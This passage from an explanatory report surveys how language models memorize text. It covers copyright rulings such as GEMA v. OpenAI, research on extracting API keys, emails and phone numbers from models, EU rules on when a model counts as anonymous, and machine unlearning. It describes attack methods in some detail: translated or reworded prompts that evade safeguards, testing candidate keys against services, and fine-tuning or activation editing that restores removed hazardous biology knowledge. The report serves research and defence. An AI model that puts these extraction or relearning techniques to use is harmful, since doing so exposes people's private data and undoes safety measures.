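OpenAI had argued that the lyrics were only "reflected" in the parameters. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, the court considered this distinction irrelevant. Under German law, a reproduction is any physical form from which a work can be made perceptible, even indirectly, and very simple prompts produced the lyrics.

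On this reasoning, a filter that blocks the lyrics would deal with only one of the two infringements. The court accepted that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but made them responsible for preventing further infringement, according to Conventus Law's *Landmark Ruling of the Munich Regional Court*.

The judgment isn't final, as OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. On 31 July 2026, the lower court applied the same view to the music generator Suno, in a decision that also isn't final. It ordered the company to stop storing six musical works as parameters in its model, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*.

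Other courts may not follow. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court decided that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy. MediaLaws' *GEMA v OpenAI* discusses this contrast. Liu and colleagues think the High Court might have decided differently if it had seen evidence that the weights retained copies.

A Hungarian publisher's lawsuit against Google has brought questions about training before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, advised the judges to declare those questions inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. If the judges agree, the case may not produce a binding answer on training for the whole EU.

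Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect US courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract, a result they consider unsatisfying as policy. A permission rule has to answer a similar question, because the risk from stored text depends on who could extract it and with how much effort. But an administrator may care about text that no court would call a copy, such as a single line from a medical record.

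### From famous books to rare secrets

Models best reproduce books that appear many times online, in full copies, extracts and quotations, so the Harry Potter figures don't indicate the chance of recovering a password. Among the 81 books that Liu and colleagues tested, recall rose with the number of ratings a book had on the review site Goodreads, with a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 would be a perfect match. A password that appeared in one leaked email has not been repeated in this way, and Carlini and colleagues found that models rarely reproduce passages that occur only a few times.

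The testers also knew which text they were looking for, so they could supply the opening words or a detailed plot summary and then compare the output with the book. Someone who wants an unknown person's diagnosis often has neither the surrounding text nor a way to tell a true answer from an invented one.

In other respects a secret is easier to recover than a book because it is shorter. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 98%, it will produce a 50-token passage exactly in about 36% of tries (0.98⁵⁰) and a five-token code in about 90% (0.98⁵). The scoring rules for books also deliberately exclude short strings. Near-verbatim recall counts only passages of at least 100 words, so a model that reproduced a customer's account number perfectly would still score zero.

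An access key must also be recovered exactly, because one wrong character stops it from working, whereas a novel with a few wrong words is still substantially the same novel. Measuring the risk to secrets therefore requires experiments on secrets themselves.

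## Can passwords, access keys and personal details be recovered?

Researchers have recovered access keys, email addresses and phone numbers from language models, including six keys from models in public use. Success depends heavily on how often a secret appeared in the training data and how closely the prompt matches the text that came before the secret.

### How secrets get into training data

Programmers often type access keys directly into their code and then publish the code by mistake. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.6 million new secrets in code published on GitHub in 2025, 34% more than the year before. (GitGuardian sells software that finds such leaks.) Keys also end up in the code of web pages, where any visitor can read them, and people put email addresses and phone numbers on blogs and forums. Software that gathers web text for training collects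 all of this.

Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, describes how Truffle Security, another security company, scanned one release of Common Crawl for working keys and passwords. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that developers use for training, and the release covered 2.67 billion pages. The scanner tried each suspected key or password with the service it belonged to, and found 11,908 that the services accepted. About 63% of them appeared on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

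A much larger scan covered the public datasets on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 working keys and passwords in 6,003 datasets. Most had leaked somewhere else first, then spread as people built new datasets from old ones, so 44% were in more than one dataset. A model may not be trained on all those copies, since its developer may use only one of the datasets, or remove keys and duplicates before training. The repeats in Common Crawl matter more because they are all in one collection.

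Chatbot conversations are a newer source of leaked keys. A key that someone pasted into a single ChatGPT conversation ended up in 1,131 public datasets after the conversation was included in a published collection of chat logs. A provider that trains on its users' conversations could take in such keys even if no one publishes them. Ayrey also traced a working cloud key to a Brazilian lending company, where someone had pasted code into a chatbot.

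Companies that fine-tune a model on their own data may give it more secrets per document than the public web would. GitGuardian found secrets in 32.2% of internal code repositories and 5.6% of public ones, perhaps because programmers are less careful with code they don't expect outsiders to see. About 28% of the leaks it tracked appeared only outside code, in places such as workplace chat.

### Access keys

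In 2024, Yizhan Huang and colleagues tested code-completion tools, which suggest the next part of a program. According to *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), Huang's team took GitHub files containing access keys, removed the keys and had the tools fill the gaps. This test requires the file that the key came from, and a later method for open models requires the model's probabilities, which commercial services usually hide.

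Zhao and colleagues tested what an attacker could do without either. They put each of 500 unpublished working keys, 100 from each of five services, into a short program. They fine-tuned three open models on these programs, then tried to recover the keys using only the models' text output. The table shows how many of each 100 keys they recovered with the better of two versions of their method.

| Service | DeepSeek-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Llama 3 8B |
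|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 62 | 56 | 65 |
| DeepSeek | 57 | 45 | 54 |
| OpenRouter | 45 | 41 | 51 |
| Stripe | 5 | 20 | 60 |
| OpenAI | 6 | 13 | 17 |
| Average | 35.0 | 35.0 | 49.4 |
| Average with greedy decoding | 28.0 | 30.0 | 44.2 |

Greedy decoding recovered most of what the more elaborate method did. Key length may explain part of the variation between services, since longer keys are harder to reproduce exactly. A DeepSeek key has about 35 characters, and a Claude key has about 108.

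The models also invented many strings that looked like keys. When the prompts stayed close to the original programs, about 24% of the plausible candidates for Google keys were real, compared with 2.4%, or roughly one in 41, for OpenAI keys. The researchers could check candidates against a list of the planted keys. To discard invented keys without the list, they used filters that rejected strings with the wrong format or suspicious repetition. The repetition filters raised the real share only from 6.2% to 6.9% in one comparison. An attacker could instead try each candidate with the service, as Truffle Security's scanner does, and would need only about 41 attempts on average to find a real OpenAI key.

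These rates don't indicate how many keys an ordinary model has memorized, because the fine-tuning data consisted entirely of short programs with keys in them, and keys make up a tiny part of normal training data. The experiment does show that hiding a model's weights and probabilities only weakly protects the keys it has memorized.

The researchers then tested three deployed systems. Qwen3-27B produced two DeepSeek keys and one Google key, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one DeepSeek key, and Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two. A GitHub search found public copies of all six. A model is very unlikely to invent a random 35-character string that is also on GitHub, so the matches are good evidence that the models memorized the keys.

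They are weaker evidence that the keys worked. The researchers didn't try them, for ethical reasons, so some may have expired or been dummy keys from a tutorial. The paper presents the six as examples and gives no success rate for the deployed systems.

### Email addresses, phone numbers and social media handles

Changing a phone number is much harder than cancelling an access key, and the old number may already be in a model. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would reproduce personal details from web text in the Pile, a public training collection. Their sample contained 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. For each one, they gave a model the 200 tokens that came before it and checked whether greedy decoding produced it exactly.

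The researchers tested seven open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Two GPT-Neo models and GPT-J are known to have been trained on the Pile. The other four were Llama and Qwen models, whose developers haven't published their training data. The researchers also translated the prompts into four languages, and separately reworded the English prompts while keeping the general meaning. The table shows how many details two of the models got right.

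| Model and type of detail | Original English | French | Italian | Spanish | German | Reworded English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B, handles | 1,020 | 426 | 450 | 444 | 337 | 284 |
| GPT-J 6B, emails | 726 | 121 | 114 | 108 | 109 | 226 |
| GPT-J 6B, phone numbers | 495 | 18 | 16 | 21 | 5 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, handles | 591 | 479 | 439 | 440 | 361 | 181 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, emails | 328 | 210 | 204 | 227 | 193 | 123 |
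| Qwen2.5 7B, phone numbers | 285 | 54 | 58 | 61 | 10 | 31 |

With the original English prompts, GPT-J produced 11.3% of the handles, 15.5% of the email addresses and 16.5% of the phone numbers. Phone numbers leaked at the highest rate in five of the seven models. Nazare and colleagues describe handles as the type that leaks most, but that reflects how many handles were in the sample.

The models had probably never seen the translated prompts, since web searches for a sample of 600 found no copies. Yet Qwen2.5 7B, which had a lot of multilingual training, produced between 61% and 81% as many handles in the other languages as in English. GPT-J, trained mostly on English, produced between 33% and 44% as many. A safeguard that recognizes only English requests would therefore miss many leaks.

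In the multilingual models, rewording the prompt reduced recovery more than translating it did, with a few exceptions among the German phone numbers. Across all seven models, reworded English prompts recovered 20% to 42% as many handles and email addresses as the originals, and 7% to 11% as many phone numbers. This matters because someone who has the exact 200 tokens before a phone number probably has the web page, and so the number too, while a stranger who has to guess the wording will recover much less.

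The counts don't separate memorized details from good guesses. A handle or email address can often be guessed from a person's name, which may be in the prompt, but a phone number can't. That may be one reason phone numbers were the hardest to recover in other languages.

Most of the details the models produced were also wrong. With French prompts, Qwen2.5 7B produced an email address 3,326 times and got it right 210 times. A service rejects an invented access key, but an invented phone number may well belong to somebody else.

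### How often a record has to recur

Nobody controlled how many times each detail appeared in the Pile. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, did control this, by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset with 75,000 other examples. Each detail appeared between one and 50 times. They then gave four small models the text that came before each detail and used greedy decoding. These are the shares that the models produced, averaged over three training runs:

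| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.8% | 9.1% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0.2% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

After ten copies, most of the details could be recovered from two of the models and almost none from the other two. The details differed for each number of copies, so some might have been easier to memorize. To rule this out, Noor and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 with the same 50 details for every number of copies. The model produced none of them after one copy, 36% after five and 90% after ten.

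The results also depended on the training settings. In a second set of runs, the researchers chose the settings that worked best for each model's ordinary tasks. With ten copies, the rate rose from 1% to 94% for Gemma 3 and from zero to 96% for VaultGemma. Gemma 3 also produced 30% of the details that appeared once, although this figure varied widely between runs. A company therefore can't assume as a general rule that a record is safe if it appears fewer than, say, five times.

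Google pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one training example can affect a model. This protects the pretraining data but not the data a customer adds later. When the researchers also used differential privacy during fine-tuning, they extracted nothing from any of the four models, but this reduced accuracy. Llama's accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another fell from 79% to 47%.

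Membership tests did little to identify which records were at risk. One recent method scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting which planted details the models would produce, and a simple method based on the model's loss scored 0.69. A company therefore has to try extracting its customers' details from the model to find out whether they can be recovered.

The setup made extraction easier than it would be in many products. Part of the fine-tuning taught the models to fill in missing private details, and training went over the data three times. But the models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and larger models generally memorize more.

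### When the EU counts a model as anonymous

A similar question arises under European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people but not anonymous information. In 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to ensure the law is applied consistently across Europe, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

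The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) answered no, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators have to judge each model separately. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model is insignificant. This includes extraction that works only with some probability.
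- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

Regulators have to consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, much as researchers combine the chance of success per try with a realistic number of tries. The legal concern is wider, though, because the EDPB also mentions membership inference and the extraction of inaccurate details about a person. A model that usually gets phone numbers wrong therefore isn't automatically anonymous. A model designed to supply details from its training data, or to imitate a particular person's voice, can never be anonymous.

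If a model is anonymous and using it involves no other personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation. If it isn't anonymous, the company using it is processing personal data, even if another company trained it. Regulators should then consider whether the company using the model checked that the developer had obtained the data lawfully. In the repetition experiment, Gemma 2 produced 88% of the details that appeared ten times. A model like that would be hard to classify as anonymous if the details belonged to real customers.

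In July 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of new general guidance, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, the same information can be anonymous for one organization and personal data for another, depending on what each could realistically do with it. Data can safely be treated as anonymous if no relevant party can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer things about the person from it. Data that fail any of these criteria need further analysis.

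Under the 2024 opinion, regulators are directed to the board's latest guidance on anonymization, so the new criteria will probably affect how they judge models. Weights might then count as anonymous for a stranger but not for an employee who has the original letters and can copy their wording into a prompt. The consultation on the draft ran until 30 October 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain* (2026).

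### Which secrets are most at risk

One objection is that most of what researchers have recovered from real models was already public or has expired. The claim that it was already public is largely right for access keys. All six keys recovered from the deployed systems were also on GitHub, and someone looking for working keys would find far more by scanning public datasets, as Truffle Security did. As long as a key is still public elsewhere, the model adds little to the danger, and the owner should cancel the key in any case.

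Secrets often remain valid for years. GitGuardian rechecked secrets that worked when it found them in 2022, and 64% still worked four years later. A model can also retain personal details after the public copies disappear. Someone who gets a website to remove their phone number can't get it removed from every model trained on the page. It is unclear how often this happens, because Nazare and colleagues didn't check whether the details they recovered were still online.

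The objection that the data is already public fails for private data used in fine-tuning, which may have no public copy. Such data can also be easier to extract. A regular customer's address may recur in dozens of messages, and company letters often follow a template, so an employee or another customer could reproduce the words before the address as a prompt.

Secrets are therefore most at risk when they recur in private fine-tuning data in predictable wording, especially if their owners can't change them. A phone number that appeared once on an obscure web page is much safer, particularly from someone who doesn't know the surrounding text. The risk to salaries and diagnoses is less clear. They probably recur less often than email addresses, but neither the web-text experiment nor the repetition experiment tested them.

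## Can stored knowledge be deleted after training?

A company that finds customers' phone numbers in its fine-tuned model can discard the model, try to block the numbers in its output, or try to remove them from the weights. Researchers call the last option unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Developers have tried it on hazardous knowledge as well as on secrets. Most unlearning methods stop a model from giving the information when asked directly, but a small amount of further training usually brings much of it back.

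### What counts as deletion

Researchers call the data they want to remove the forget set, and the data the model should keep the retain set. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, write the usual goal as

unlearned model ≈ A(D without F)

where A is the training procedure, D is all the training data and F is the forget set. In words, the altered model should be indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the forget set. The goal doesn't require complete ignorance. A model that never read about an author born in Kuwait City can still guess that the author has an Arabic name.

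*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of unlearning. Exact unlearning gives the model weights that could have come from retraining without the unwanted data, while approximate unlearning requires only that its outputs be similar to those of a model retrained that way. The difference matters because two models can answer every question the same way and still differ in what an attacker can extract from them.

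In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) give a strict definition of what it means to remove a single fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, and the training data had reflected that, the weights after unlearning should be no different, apart from the randomness of training. Mathematically, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer, which measures how much one reveals about the other, should be zero.

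When developers want a model to forget a secret, the forget set is a real part of the training data, such as the letters that contain a phone number. Nobody can find every document about a hazardous topic among trillions of words, so developers instead collect sample texts on the topic and try to remove the whole ability. The point of comparison is therefore a model that never saw anything on the topic.

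Some facts also follow from others. A model that has lost the fact that Anna is Ben's mother can work it out if it still has the fact that Ben is Anna's son. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested 55 facts about family relationships and found that removing one could require removing more than ten others. None of the four methods it tried both removed at least 80% of the necessary facts and kept at least 80% of the rest.

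### Exact deletion means training again

Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one. A document used early in training therefore affects every later step, and nobody can subtract its contribution without redoing those steps. The general way to guarantee exact deletion is to remove the document from the data and train the model again.

Retraining a model to remove private data costs less if the data was used only in fine-tuning. A company that kept the pretrained model it started from can repeat just the fine-tuning, leaving out the data of the customer who asked for deletion. If the data was in the pretraining text, the developer would have to repeat the pretraining, which for a large model is far too expensive to do for each request.

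Training separate models on different parts of the data reduces the computation needed to delete a record. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 shards, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions, for example by a vote. To delete a record, the developer removes it from its shard and retrains only that shard's model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation of retraining all of them. Li and colleagues associate this kind of partitioning with the smaller models that came before large language models.

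Splitting the training data among 20 separate models suits language models less well. Each model learns from only a twentieth of the text, and language models best memorize text that occurs many times. If ten copies of a passage are assigned to the 20 shards at random, they will be in about eight shards on average, so deleting the passage means retraining about eight models. Hazardous knowledge is likely to be in all 20. A developer who knows in advance what may need to be deleted can do better by filtering it out before training or by training it into a removable part of the model.

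### Approximate methods and their objectives

Approximate methods continue to train the existing model with a two-part objective. One part makes the model worse on the forget set, and the other keeps it close to normal on the retain set. The methods differ mainly in how they define "worse".

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. It changes the weights to minimize

average of log π(x) over the forget set

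where π(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x. The trouble is that this quantity has no lower limit, so the training goes on pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and damages everything else. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, tested it on TOFU, a benchmark with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they used gradient ascent alone to remove a tenth of the authors from a model with 1 billion parameters, its score on what it should have kept fell to zero. Adding a retain term raised the score to 0.44, compared with 0.59 for a retrained model.

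Negative preference optimization, or NPO, weakens the push as the text becomes less likely. If π₀(x) is the probability before unlearning and r = π(x)/π₀(x), the loss for one text is

−(2/β) log σ(−β log r), which equals (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Here σ is the function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a setting chosen by the developer. The loss approaches zero as r does, but never goes below it. Compared with gradient ascent, NPO multiplies each update by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 0.1, a common choice, this factor falls from 1 at the start to about 0.18 when the text has become ten billion times less likely under the model. A 50-token passage reaches that point when each token is only about 37% less likely than before.

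Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. At a chosen layer, RMU minimizes

‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

where h is the activation in the model during unlearning, h₀ is the activation in the original model, u is a random direction, and c and α are settings. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward the random direction, and the second holds the activations on other text where they were.

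The direction has to stay the same throughout. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond forgetting* that if the software drew a new direction at each step, the pushes would point in unrelated directions and the activations would stay close to the original. They describe a fixed direction as flooding the model's internal signal with noise, which obscures its access to the knowledge. On this account, RMU disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text without necessarily erasing anything, and later layers may still contain what they did before.

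All these methods can also damage knowledge that nobody asked to remove, because models store different things in overlapping ways. Li and colleagues show that an attacker could exploit this by requesting the deletion of permitted names whose internal representations overlap with those of a brand or medical concept. Even if the provider carries out this legitimate request correctly, the model gets worse on that brand or concept.

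### The WMDP test

The usual test of whether hazardous knowledge has been removed is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced together with RMU in 2024. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 1,273 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The tester counts the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would refuse to answer in conversation. Testers usually also run MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, to check that the model has kept its other knowledge.

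RMU works well when nobody attacks the model. On Zephyr 7B, an open model, it cut the biology score from 64.4% to 29.9%, while the MMLU score fell by only one percentage point. These results are close to what a developer would want from a model that had never studied the subject. But a low score could mean that the weights no longer contain the knowledge or that the model has stopped using it.

### The 2024 evidence that methods hide knowledge

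Two studies from 2024 were designed to distinguish between these possibilities. They are old for this field, but researchers still use their test designs.

Deeb and Roger's idea was to train the model on some of the deleted facts and test it on others. They divided facts into five groups, chosen so that knowing four groups wouldn't help anyone guess the fifth. They removed all five from Llama 3 8B, then retrained the model on four groups, 628 facts in total, and tested it on the 157 facts in the fifth. The retraining didn't contain the answers to the test, so any large recovery had to come from the weights. They scored the result as

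recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all the methods tested, including RMU and gradient ascent with a retain term, on three sets of facts from pretraining, one of which was a cleaned-up version of WMDP. This ratio slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right, but most of the knowledge was still there. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is four-fifths of the way from chance back to the original.

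The results were different when the researchers used fine-tuning to teach the model made-up birthdays and then removed them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three removal methods but stayed high for the third, RMU. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31% after the same retraining, so a rate below 35% means little or nothing came back. The low rates are encouraging for a company that wants to remove customer data, but they come from a single dataset.

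Łucki and colleagues attacked Zephyr 7B after RMU, after NPO, and after ordinary training to refuse hazardous questions. The table shows the biology scores.

| State of the model | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on ten examples from the retain set | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After cancelling the directions that the treatment added to the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
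| With a specially optimized prefix in the prompt | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |

Before unlearning with RMU, the model scored 64.4% on the biology questions. Training the unlearned model on ten examples from the retain set, which by design contained none of the hazardous material, almost undid RMU. The model then answered about 400 more questions correctly, and ten examples can't have taught it that many answers. A second attack gives even clearer evidence that the knowledge was still in the weights, because it leaves them unchanged and only alters the activations while the model runs. With RMU, this attack restored the model's full original score. By these measures, unlearning did no better overall than teaching the model to refuse.

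### Recovery from harmless training data

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found that whether further training makes a model recover a forgotten fact depends more on the form of the training sentences than on their subject. They used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the TOFU authors, and removed ten of those authors from it. They then tested whether the model could still give an author's full name when the question mentioned only details such as the place and date of birth.

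The researchers then compared two kinds of further training. One used other facts about the deleted authors, such as where they were born. The other used questions in the same form about different authors and never mentioned the deleted ones. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on other facts about the deleted authors brought back none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on questions about different authors brought names back within a few steps. In a separate test on Harry Potter knowledge, meaningless filler text restored about as much as descriptions of the character did.

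Answers to the full-name questions repeated much the same stock words, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning made those words much less likely but the names only somewhat less likely, so when later training restored the stock words, the model gave the names again.

Yoon and colleagues also worked with facts added by fine-tuning but recovered them, which complicates the encouraging result for made-up birthdays. One possible reason for the difference is that Deeb and Roger removed facts written as plain sentences and retrained on multiple-choice questions, so the form changed. Business letters often follow a template, which makes them more like the author questions. A company that deletes one customer's data and then fine-tunes the model on letters to other customers could accidentally restore the deleted data.

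Yoon and colleagues also found that rewording the forget set in many ways before unlearning is a partial remedy. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the reworded questions, none of the names came back, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

Deleted knowledge can also survive in other languages. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning should hold up in foreign languages, among other conditions, but that methods often fail to work robustly. Yoon and colleagues cite 2024 work by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who got unlearned information out of a model by translating the questions. This is unsurprising, since models in the tests described earlier often reproduced Twitter handles and phone numbers after a translated prompt.

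### Newer methods under attack

BLADE, a method Toufikuzzaman and colleagues introduced in August 2026, makes the model uncertain about the next token in the forget set. Once the uncertainty about a token reaches 70% of its maximum, the method stops increasing it. Between steps, it repairs any damage to the model's performance on the retain set.

The unlearning method resists attackers well if they can only send prompts. On TOFU, two jailbreak prompts recovered the deleted answer between 2% and 3% of the time, compared with over 50% for the weakest competing method. Optimized 20-token strings added to the question succeeded on at most 8% of the 25 questions tested. But when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forget set for a single pass, its overall score fell by 69% on average, compared with 61% for the closest competing method.

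That fall is hard to interpret, because training on the deleted answers also teaches them again. A model retrained without data on the authors would lose points too, and the researchers didn't run that comparison. The result shows that BLADE doesn't stop someone with the original data from putting it back, but it doesn't show how much of that data had stayed in the weights after deletion.

BLADE also overshoots the formal goal. Its overall score on TOFU was about 0.80, while the retrained model, which by definition has forgotten perfectly, scored between 0.66 and 0.68. The score rises when a model's answers differ from the deleted ones. A retrained model makes sensible guesses that get some words right, whereas BLADE sometimes produces gibberish. Anyone who saw gibberish in response to one name and fluent answers about others could tell that the developer had deleted something about that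 person.

Minor Component Unlearning, or MCU, is aimed directly at relearning. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, started by measuring which changes to the activations survive further training. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, which many texts share, and only slightly along thousands of others. The usual methods mostly change the shared directions, and further training often reversed more than 90% of those changes. Under simplifying assumptions, Xiao and colleagues derive that the share reversed after T steps is about

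1 − e^(−kσ²T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along a direction and k is a constant. If one direction has a hundredth of the variance of another, an attacker needs a hundred times as many steps to reverse the same share of the change. MCU therefore leaves the shared directions out of the unlearning objective, which forces the changes into the minor ones.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's procedure. The table shows biology scores on a filtered part of WMDP. The best combination adds MCU to two earlier techniques: MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of certain layers, and CIR, which filters each update to the weights.

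| Method | General exam (MMLU) | Biology after unlearning | Biology after retraining on other deleted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 56.1% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| NPO | 51.9% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The result in the last row improves on those from 2024. After the attack, the model scored about as well as it would have by guessing, and it had lost almost none of its general knowledge. A second attack used the original model as a guide to restore the old activations, and MCU resisted this attack better than the alternatives.

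But the test was small. The biology set had 144 questions, and only a fifth of them, about 29, were kept for the final score, so the gap between the last two rows is about one question. On cybersecurity, a variant without MCU did better, scoring 28.5% after the attack against 31.6% with MCU. Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, or whether compressing the model restores the knowledge. RepNoise, an earlier defence against retraining, failed when Deeb and Roger tried a wider range of training settings, so MCU needs similar testing by people trying to break it.

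### Copying the behaviour into a new model

The best evidence that knowledge can be removed comes from Lee and colleagues, who began with a negative result. They trained a small model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the English-only model's almost perfectly on both Korean and English text.

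The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the other model when both were trained on it. Its weights had kept something useful that didn't show in its outputs. This is a serious problem for approximate unlearning, because even perfectly matching a retrained model's outputs doesn't remove the knowledge.

Lee and colleagues got a positive result when they instead trained a model with random weights to match the same outputs, a process called distillation. This model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one, because it had copied only the behaviour, which contained no Korean. They got similar results when they distilled an ordinary unlearned model, although the outcome depended on how well the first unlearning had worked. They saw the same pattern in arithmetic tests, where they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

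Distillation after unlearning requires less labeling than retraining. To retrain a model without hazardous material, a developer has to find all of it in the training data. With distillation, the developer labels only a small sample (less than 0.01% of the data in these experiments), uses it for unlearning, and then uses the rest of the data without sorting it.

The drawback is the cost of training a whole new model. To reduce it, the researchers damaged the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing:

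new starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise

The setting α controls how much of the original weights is removed, from none at 0 to all at 1, and β controls the strength of the noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. More damage made the removed knowledge harder to relearn, but the repair took longer. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as a retrained model did, and the process used 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining.

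That saves some money, but it is still very expensive for a large model, and far too expensive to do for each customer who asks for deletion. Developers who already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones could add an unlearning step first at little extra cost.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. On WMDP, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a mild version of the method slowed relearning in all the tests, but the MMLU score dropped by 4.88% on average. Some other methods had a similar trade-off between resistance to relearning and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training used. The experiments did not test the method on a frontier-sized model or on individual secrets. Removing one customer's phone number while keeping another's is a different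 task from removing a whole language.

### What the attacker can do

How well unlearning works depends on whether an attacker can send prompts, can also fine-tune the model, or has the weights.

A good recent method gives real protection against someone who can only send prompts. BLADE's rates of 2% to 3% are low, though the tests took only one answer per prompt from a small model, and an attacker can try many times. Łucki and colleagues needed the weights to find a prefix that recovered most of the biology score, but anyone who can send prompts can use such a prefix once it is found. If a company's model is a lightly modified version of an open one, an attacker could look for a prefix on the open version and try it on the company's.

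Customers of a fine-tuning service can alter a model's weights without seeing them. Ten harmless examples were enough to undo most of RMU's unlearning. The provider can inspect what customers upload, but Yoon and colleagues point out that a filter for forbidden topics won't catch text that resembles forbidden material only in form. Rejecting all such text would turn away ordinary customers. Commercial models showed a similar weakness in the Murakami experiment described earlier, where fine-tuning on one novelist's books restored recall of other authors' books. MCU might help, but its tests used open models, not a commercial service. The provider can still test each fine-tuned version for the deleted knowledge before letting the customer use it.

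An attacker who has the weights can retrain the model, edit its activations, or remove the small share of weights responsible for the unlearning (0.9% for RMU), with no provider to limit the number of attempts. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so a better unlearning method next year won't help with a model released today. Standard approximate unlearning methods offer little protection against such an attacker. Distillation into a fresh model and the best MCU combination appear to offer much more, but the evidence comes from small models and a limited set of attacks.

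Even perfect removal can be undone if an attacker can find the information elsewhere. Someone who has the weights and a collection of papers on dangerous pathogens can teach the model what it lacks, as they could with a model that never had the knowledge, so removal only adds to the attacker's work. If the attacker can't find another copy of a customer's phone number, they can't teach it to the model, and removal would be final.

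### In what sense knowledge is unremovable

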